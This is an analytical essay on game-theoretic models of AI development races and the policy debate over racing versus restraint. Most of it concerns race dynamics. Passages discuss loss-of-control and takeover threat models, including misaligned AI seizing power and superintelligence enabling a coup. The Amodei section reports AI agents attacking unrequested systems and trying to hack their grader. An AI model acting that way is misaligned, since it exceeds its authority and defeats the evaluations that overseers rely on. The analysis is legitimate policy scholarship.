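Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row of the table. This surprised Armstrong and colleagues, because one might expect secrecy to make a race more dangerous.

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, can see when a small cut in safety might decide the race. The effect is clearest when capability matters more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 4, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, about 8 per cent if each knows its own capability and about 23 per cent if both capabilities are public. Teams that know only their own capability launch a risky system only when both are weak, whereas teams whose capabilities are public need only be close, which happens more often.

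The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed this assumption by adding luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)). They call *m* the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory, not how much victory is worth. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and more than 99 per cent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

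More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have little reason to sacrifice safety when luck will decide the outcome. The effect of openness also depends on how much luck matters. In an example with *μ* at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from sacrificing safety to risk much. A state that knows neither side's capability is still at least as safe as one that knows only its own.

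They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. A state's caution then also makes disaster less likely if its rival wins, an outcome the state values less than its own victory. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each state's safety level is 45 per cent lower than in a race in which only the winner's precautions count.

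Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans but did not show them the missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and did not set off a race with its neighbours.

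These cases fit the model only loosely. The danger in the missile race came mainly from the size of the arsenals, whereas the model is about a technology that goes wrong because its builder rushed. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the scientists were much surer that a bomb would work, and the American government greatly increased its spending on the project, which reached 0.4 per cent of GDP in 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive as the science became clearer. If AI follows the same pattern, the temptation to cut corners will be strongest near the end, when developers can see what remains to be done.

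### What the enmity scale assumes

Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. The most alarming figures in the table are for an enmity of exactly 1, where developers consider losing the race as bad as a global catastrophe.

A developer might hate its rival and still regard a disaster as far worse than defeat. Suppose it values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −10. The model sets disaster at 0 and victory at 1, so defeat becomes 10/11 and the developer's enmity is only about 0.09. With two such teams, public capabilities and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 per cent to about 9 per cent. In this model, fear of catastrophe makes teams much more careful if they fear it more than losing. Roussel and colleagues give catastrophe a separate cost, with no upper limit, and find that if this cost is high enough, a state may pause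 even while its rival races.

The model also leaves out the possibility of pausing or agreeing to wait, because some team always launches an AI. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond if a rival becomes more careful. An actual race could last for years, and developers would learn more about the technology along the way.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) allows for this kind of learning. In its model, two states study a dangerous technology over many periods and decide in each one whether to use it. A state that has mastered the technology can use it safely and is certain to succeed. Before then, it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. Victory is worth 0, defeat −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* between 0 and 1.

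If two states are level and one expects the other to wait for mastery, waiting gives it an even chance of winning, which is worth −*e*/2. If it instead uses a well-understood version now, there is a probability *q* that the race ends, including a probability *δ* that it ends in disaster rather than victory. Early use is better than waiting if *eq*/2 is greater than *δ*. If *q* is 12.5 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, a state will use the technology early when its enmity, *e*, is above 0.16. Even fairly low enmity can therefore be enough when the risk of each attempt is small.

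A state that has fallen behind expects to lose if it waits, but it also understands the technology less well, so any attempt to use it is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that such a state gambles when its enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance. The danger falls if this state catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands better. A laggard with moderate enmity or poor technology is more likely to hold back, and the danger rises if it catches up. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might.

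Safety research can also increase the total risk in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they can build if the risk of each attempt is below about 17 per cent. When the risk is above about 20 per cent, they can settle on a much more cautious equilibrium. A modest improvement in safety could therefore encourage them to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone, an effect known as risk compensation. Once the risk is low enough for both states to use the technology anyway, further improvements make the race safer.

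The researchers studied the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might act less safely. Their results still count against a simple version of the view that racing makes early deployment rational, because some competitors in the model wait until the technology is safe. Whether they wait depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### The RAND prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, models when two countries would hurry to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk reduction. The first to succeed gets a benefit of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates,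 both lose *c*, which represents the added danger.

Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. Accelerating therefore adds 0.5 − *x* to a country's chance of finishing first whatever its rival does, and this gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, the country must weigh this gain against the loss, *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear *c* anyway, so accelerating too adds no further loss.

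The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The gain from accelerating is then 16, which is more than *c*. The payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

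Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If *c* rises to 30, the game becomes a trust dilemma. Because *x* cannot be less than zero, accelerating is never worth more than half the difference between *A* and *B*. In this example, any cost above 40 would therefore rule out a prisoner's dilemma, however much acceleration improved a country's chances.

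Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn smaller returns until AGI arrives. A country that would otherwise accelerate may keep to the baseline if doing so brings better returns in the meantime. Suppose neither country can change its policy once the race begins. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating has a net gain of 6. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, restraint is worthwhile if it returns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be more than 6. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI seems close, even if nothing else has changed.

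### The suicide region

Tan takes this view furthest, arguing that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to launch (see the earlier comparison with nuclear deterrence). Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that one side will launch if the other doesn't, whereas the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start racing.

Let *V* be the prize, with *I*, *D* and *π* again standing for the cost of the project, each side's loss from a disaster and the chance of success. If the winner takes everything, a developer compares two payoffs:

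- Launch first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival launch first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels out, so the developer should launch first if *πV* is greater than *I*.

With the earlier figures (*I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 100), the threshold is 12.5 for a racing developer and 37.5 for one without a rival. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 30, the expected value is −6 for launching first and −20 for letting the rival launch, so the developer launches even though it expects a loss. The region widens as *D* grows, because only its upper limit rises.

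Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would end the race. Such an accident might convince both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but it would not change the threshold of 12.5. Tan expects it to help only if it leads governments to change the rewards and penalties.

One proposal is a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 200, twice the value of *D*, would raise the threshold to 62.5, the level at which a planner who cared about both sides would launch. Tan accepts that no company or country could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. The other proposal is to share the prize, and guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would also raise the threshold to 62.5. With equal shares, neither side would gain by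 going first.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the argument to a wider audience and says that the United States and China are already in the suicide region. Tan's paper also places them there, but the model cannot show this. Doing so would require estimates of the prize, the harm from a disaster and the chance of success, which Tan does not provide.

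### Whether the catastrophe cancels out

Tan's result holds if the rival would launch at the same moment and with the same chance of success. But in Tan's own model, safety improves with research time. A rival that launches later would therefore have a safer system. Let *π*′ be the rival's chance of success if the developer lets it go first. The expected losses from a disaster are no longer equal, and the developer should launch first only if:

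*πV* > *I* + (*π*′ − *π*)*D*

The table shows how large the prize must be when the developer's own chance of success is 80 per cent and the project costs 10.

| Rival's chance of success | Prize needed if a disaster costs 100 | Prize needed if a disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.25 | None |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 95% | 31.25 | 200 |

How bad a disaster would be matters to the decision unless the developer's launch and the rival's are equally likely to cause one. If the rival is more careless, the saviour premium gives the developer an extra reason to launch. If the developer has cut its own testing short to get ahead, its launch may be more dangerous than the one it wants to prevent. In that case, the worse a disaster would be, the more reason the developer has to wait.

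Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last days of a close race, when both systems are nearly ready and neither side has time to learn much more. It is less plausible months or years earlier, when developers are still deciding how much testing to do. A developer tempted to hurry may also persuade itself that its rival is careless, and so wrongly conclude that hurrying makes the world safer.

Tan also assumes that the first launch ends the race. If it does not, and both sides launch systems that each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 per cent. If one developer holds back, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so its restraint has some value even if its rival launches.

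The RAND model similarly assumes that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that the cost is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating would then add 20 to its own costs by joining in and gain only 16, so it would do better to hold back.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that lowers its safety level makes a disaster more likely if it wins, and it takes this into account. It still cuts corners because doing so also improves its chance of winning. Competition can therefore make unsafe deployment rational even for developers who care how large the danger is.

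Recent work on AI companies supports this weaker claim. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them would ruin all three. Each company considers only part of the danger to the industry, so the risk restrains it, but too weakly. In the main scenario, the companies race through the final stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen that stage to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent.

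Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to competition for the prize, and the rest to the danger that each company ignores. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, competition's share falls to about 44 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. Because that choice was built into the model, the model helps explain why companies might race so fast but is not evidence that they would.

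Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show more directly that the size of the danger can matter. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one example, safety knowledge improves at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's profits grow twice as fast with its own progress as they shrink with its rival's. If the disaster's hazard rate is below 0.5, constant racing is an equilibrium but mutual restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

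In this model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down even if its rival does not. Whether that is worthwhile for the leader depends on what the rival does next. In an example with a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns about 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout. The leader would do better to slow down if it expected the rival to join it in advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

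Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can make restraint harder. If firms can hide new systems for a time before deploying them, one can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint remains an equilibrium only if the period of hiding is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival's progress could be dangerous, but in their model no team could respond to what another had done. When firms can respond, that knowledge also lets each check that the other is holding back.

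## The view that one side should race and win

People who want the United States to win the race think a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one, whereas the models in the previous section mostly treat the competitors as interchangeable. They also think a leader can risk being careful only if it is well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to this second claim, because a bigger lead lets the leader choose a higher safety level when every team's capability is public.

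Three claims often appear together in this debate:

- It is better to be ahead of the rival.
- It is better to develop AI faster.
- It is acceptable to deploy a system before verifying it.

A person can hold any one of them without the others, and many who want a lead reject early deployment.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for winning comes from the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner (2024). He sets out the argument about China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has five premises:

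1. A lead of a year or two on superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
2. China could catch up, by building faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.
3. An authoritarian government with such an advantage could conquer other countries and make its own rule permanent.
4. Making superintelligence safe may require slowing down at critical moments, which only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford.
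5. A treaty could not provide the time instead, because each side would be too tempted to break it.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must get there first, with a lead of perhaps two years, and use some of that time to work on safety.

To support the first premise, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons, a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. His case that a nuclear power would be equally helpless relies on predictions about technology that nobody has built,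 such as swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missile launchers.

He has firmer evidence that China can compete. When he wrote, China could already make chips that he judged only two to three times worse for their price than Nvidia's. It had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their main discoveries. His most urgent demand is therefore to lock down the laboratories, which would protect the American lead without making anyone develop AI faster.

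Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots and so end the risk of coups and revolts. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese government intends. He prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes, and does not claim that they have the right values.

Mateusz replies that the claim that American dominance would be good needs its own defence, because a decisive advantage might also corrupt the American officials and developers who held it. Aschenbrenner accepts that anyone would find such power hard to resist, and puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition.

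His doubts about treaties depend on the first premise. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to have none would have been fragile, because a small hidden arsenal could have threatened everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty would be fragile for the same reason if a few months' lead were decisive. If such a lead brought only a modest advantage, a cheater would gain much less and a treaty would be easier to keep.

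Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of weapons in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. If so, Aschenbrenner's offer could succeed only when China had no alternative left, and the most dangerous part of the race would come before that point.

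*Against Aschenbrenner* also objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner does not think winning makes superintelligence safe. He calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and suggests that a developer might have to pause for six months while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A country far enough ahead can "cash in" some of its lead to do this. He expects the United States to race "no holds barred" if its lead is only two months.

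How much a lead can improve safety depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. In this invented example, a leader that launches immediately takes a 20 per cent risk of disaster. The table shows the risk if it first uses its whole lead for safety work.

| Lead | Risk halves every six months | Risk halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 16% | 19% |
| 6 months | 10% | 17% |
| 12 months | 5% | 14% |
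| 24 months | 1.25% | 10% |

If safety work is quick, the difference between two months and two years matters as much as Aschenbrenner thinks. But if it is slow, even two years leaves a 10 per cent risk, and getting down to 2 per cent would take more than six and a half years. A leader that spends its whole lead on safety also lets the rival catch up, so it would need a two-year lead to spend one year on safety and stay a year ahead.

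The leader must also choose to use its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader turns its whole lead into safety because it has no other use for it. A real company could use the time to win customers, and a government could use it to build weapons or extend its lead. Dario Amodei, in a passage that 404 Media quotes in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, wrote that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, since AI can help to build better AI. A country that used its lead this way couldn't use the same months to hold back for safety.

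How much a side gains by speeding up also depends on how its rival responds. Suppose an American project would finish in 24 months and a Chinese one in 36. If the Americans speed up by six months and the Chinese do not respond, the lead grows from 12 months to 18. The Americans can spend the extra six months on testing and still launch on the original date, a year ahead. If the Chinese also speed up by six months, the lead is still 12 months and both sides have less time to learn how to make their systems safe. If Chinese spies copy the American system, there is no lead.

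For this reason, some supporters of an American lead would rather slow China down than speed the United States up. Amodei, who supports export controls on chips, told ChinaTalk he worried that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic makes a similar argument in two scenarios for 2028, which The Decoder describes in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chips and on the copying of its models, and has a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does not, China almost catches up, and the close race erodes safety standards. The controls might not preserve the lead for long, however, because China could respond by investing more in its own chips.

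### Kreps's argument for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for faster development, but not for either country to win. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are.

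Kreps starts with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst. They may then build up their own forces, or attack before the rival grows stronger. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A rival's AI capabilities could be even harder to judge, because much of the progress is hidden in private code and computing clusters.

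Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what damage sanctions would do to their own economies. Each government could keep its own system but share methods for testing it. Even partial agreement between their forecasts might prevent some misunderstandings.

The argument requires openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results and the scale of training, but not the code. She recognises that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first.

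Most of the benefit may come from openness rather than speed. In 1961, the Americans did not have to build missiles faster to learn how few the Soviet Union had. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because fierce competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. The editors add that competition may make countries less willing to be open. A secret race at full speed would have the disadvantages that both writers describe.

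The two also disagree about how long the dangerous period would last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves many years of uncertainty for acceleration to remove. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, acceleration can remove only a little of the uncertainty but could take away much of the time left for testing.

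Kreps does not defend deploying unverified systems. The technical failures she discusses are errors in a system's output, and she wants armed forces to test for them early and agree on procedures for dealing with them. In arguing for speed, she says little about systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Amodei's case for slowing down while staying ahead

In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until its rivals found it better to stop competing.

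Two years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still wanted the lead but argued for slower development, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

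He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

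Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that if the democracies slow down alone, Amodei would have them slow only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei says he agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who told an audience that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

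In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", which is the saviour premium in Tan's model. The second is that China could dominate democracies militarily even if its AI were safe, which is a reason for enmity. His own essay weakens the claim about safety, because he reports that similar but less severe incidents than OpenAI's have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

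Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI would consist of. The country with the best model may not have the most factories, energy or drones. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. And a large American lead could make China think it has little time left to act.

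Others object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, so the company that would have to use up its lead has much to gain by keeping it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes the plan because he thinks it would help China.

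In the follow-up essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that by "race to the top" he means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

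In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that this plan can't buy enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The disagreement is largely about which column of the earlier table is closer to the truth. Anthropic's favourable scenario of a 12- to 24-month lead would just cover the year or two that Amodei wants, but Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence.

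| | Better to be ahead? | Better to go faster? | Acceptable to deploy before verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Only as needed to keep the lead | Expects it in a close race and wants a lead to avoid it |
| Kreps | Does not argue for it | Yes, if rivals can observe progress | Does not argue for it |
| Amodei in 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Lifland | Yes, if negotiations fail | No | No |

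### When launching first would be the lesser evil

None of these writers recommends early deployment as a policy. Lifland and Amodei both want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally. But neither wants to lose to China, which limits how much delay they would accept. If the lead ran out before the safety work was finished, they would have to give up either the lead or the verification. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That does not settle what to do about a system that might be safe but hasn't been fully checked.

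A leader with time to spare has no such dilemma. If its rival needs at least six more months, launching today instead of in five months gives up five months of safety work and adds no protection from the rival. Fear of the rival can therefore justify an early launch only when the lead is almost gone.

Even then, the launch has to stop the rival from launching its own system. In the earlier example, the leader's system has a 20 per cent risk of causing disaster and the rival's has a 30 per cent risk. If the leader launches and the rival launches anyway, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 56 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. If the leader holds back and the rival launches alone, the chance is 70 per cent. A leader with no enmity towards the rival should therefore launch only if doing so has a better than 58 per cent chance of stopping the rival. That chance is hard to reach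 unless the first system brings something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The case for launching is weaker still if the rival might wait too, or if the leader has misjudged the two risks.

Enmity makes the condition much easier to meet. Suppose the leader has an enmity of 0.5 and thinks it no better for both sides to have safe superintelligence than for only the rival to have it. The leader should then launch if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of stopping the rival. The belief that a Chinese victory would be terrible can thus matter more than any estimate of the technical risk. Countries outside the race might not feel this enmity, though they would be exposed to the same danger. If the chance of stopping the rival were 30 per cent, the leader would prefer to launch, but a country that did not mind who won would be safer if the leader held back.

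## The view that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating

Several writers argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for would also threaten the country that built it, especially if that country built it in a hurry. In their view, people who want one side to win the race overlook this danger when they compare its victory with a rival's. If these writers are right, even a government that cared only about its own survival would prefer that nobody raced.

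### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue against such proposals in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept two beliefs that supporters of a race already hold: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask what else follows from these beliefs, without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

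A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability. If AI strengthened armed forces gradually, other states could build similar systems, or interfere, before the leader gained such an advantage.

A system able to defeat a nuclear-armed rival could also defeat the state that built it if its developers lost control. The sudden leap in capability would make losing control more likely, because it would probably come from AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. Methods that controlled one generation might fail on a far more capable one before anyone had time to replace them. People also have to decide to launch a nuclear missile, whereas much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act without human decisions.

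A larger and more sudden advantage therefore strengthens both the reason to race and the reason not to. The argument is weaker against someone who expects a smaller, slower advantage, because an army might be able to defeat a system that escaped control, but that person also has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack first, and even a superintelligence that did exactly what its operators wanted could destroy democracy in the country that built it.

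The few people who controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over everyone at home. They might run a company or project, or belong to the security services, and they could stage a coup much more easily than plotters can today. Armies give some protection against coups because soldiers can refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would give similar protection only if its developers made it put the constitution above its operators' instructions. A race would leave little time to work out how to do this, and a secret project would keep the public out of the decision.

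Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition would prevent this. But that tradition protects people by limiting power, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that anything could limit power this great. If they are right, the best outcome might be an enlightened despotism.

The danger of a seizure of power may do little to restrain the people who decide whether to race, since it would harm the country but not those who seized power. The leaders of a one-party state have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear rivals in their own party or army. Loss of control over the AI is a more general reason for restraint, because it threatens the leaders of both countries.

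### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore give each side enough confidence to hold back.

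They doubt that promises could do the same, because no realistic penalty for breaking one would outweigh a state's fear for its survival. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they can show each side that the other has not started to race.

Another of their examples has a less hopeful result. Suppose the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States holds back, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control. The United States therefore builds, because building carries the lower risk. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

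Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to be so selfless, and their case for cooperation requires only that each state prefer mutual restraint out of self-interest.

### Safety work depends on being able to stop

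*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) looks more closely at what a race would do to safety research, using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any time, a developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability, and safety research raises that level. The developer uses tests to detect when its systems are approaching the limit, and must then be able to stop until the research catches up. If it has too much to lose by stopping, the tests are of little use.

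Racing also leaves less time for the research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of AI, and to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety research depends on progress in AI. More capable systems are better subjects to study, and they may eventually do much of the research. Amodei made a similar point when he said that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. But researchers need time with each new system as well as access to it, so this reply does not justify going as fast as possible.

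Nor would success in alignment remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- Whoever controls an aligned AI misuses it.
- One country attacks another to stop it from developing AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Of these catastrophes, alignment alone would prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others would also require laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time however capable AI becomes. Some of these catastrophes could happen long after the first AGI, so the winner of the race would still have to deal with them.

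Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then revise them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for a state | Supporter's view | Higher risks | Smaller prize | Gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

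Including the risks lowers the payoff for mutual racing, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate the world then reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, but a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does better to race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much cooperation can achieve. The table also overstates the payoff for racing alone, because it doesn't subtract anything for the higher risks, even though a state that races alone can also lose control.

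They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own choice affects its rival's. A government that races to protect itself may convince the other side that it must race too.

### Dangers that need no decisive advantage

Brundage argues that competition is already weakening precautions. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. When he wrote in 2025, outside testing before a release typically took a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months.

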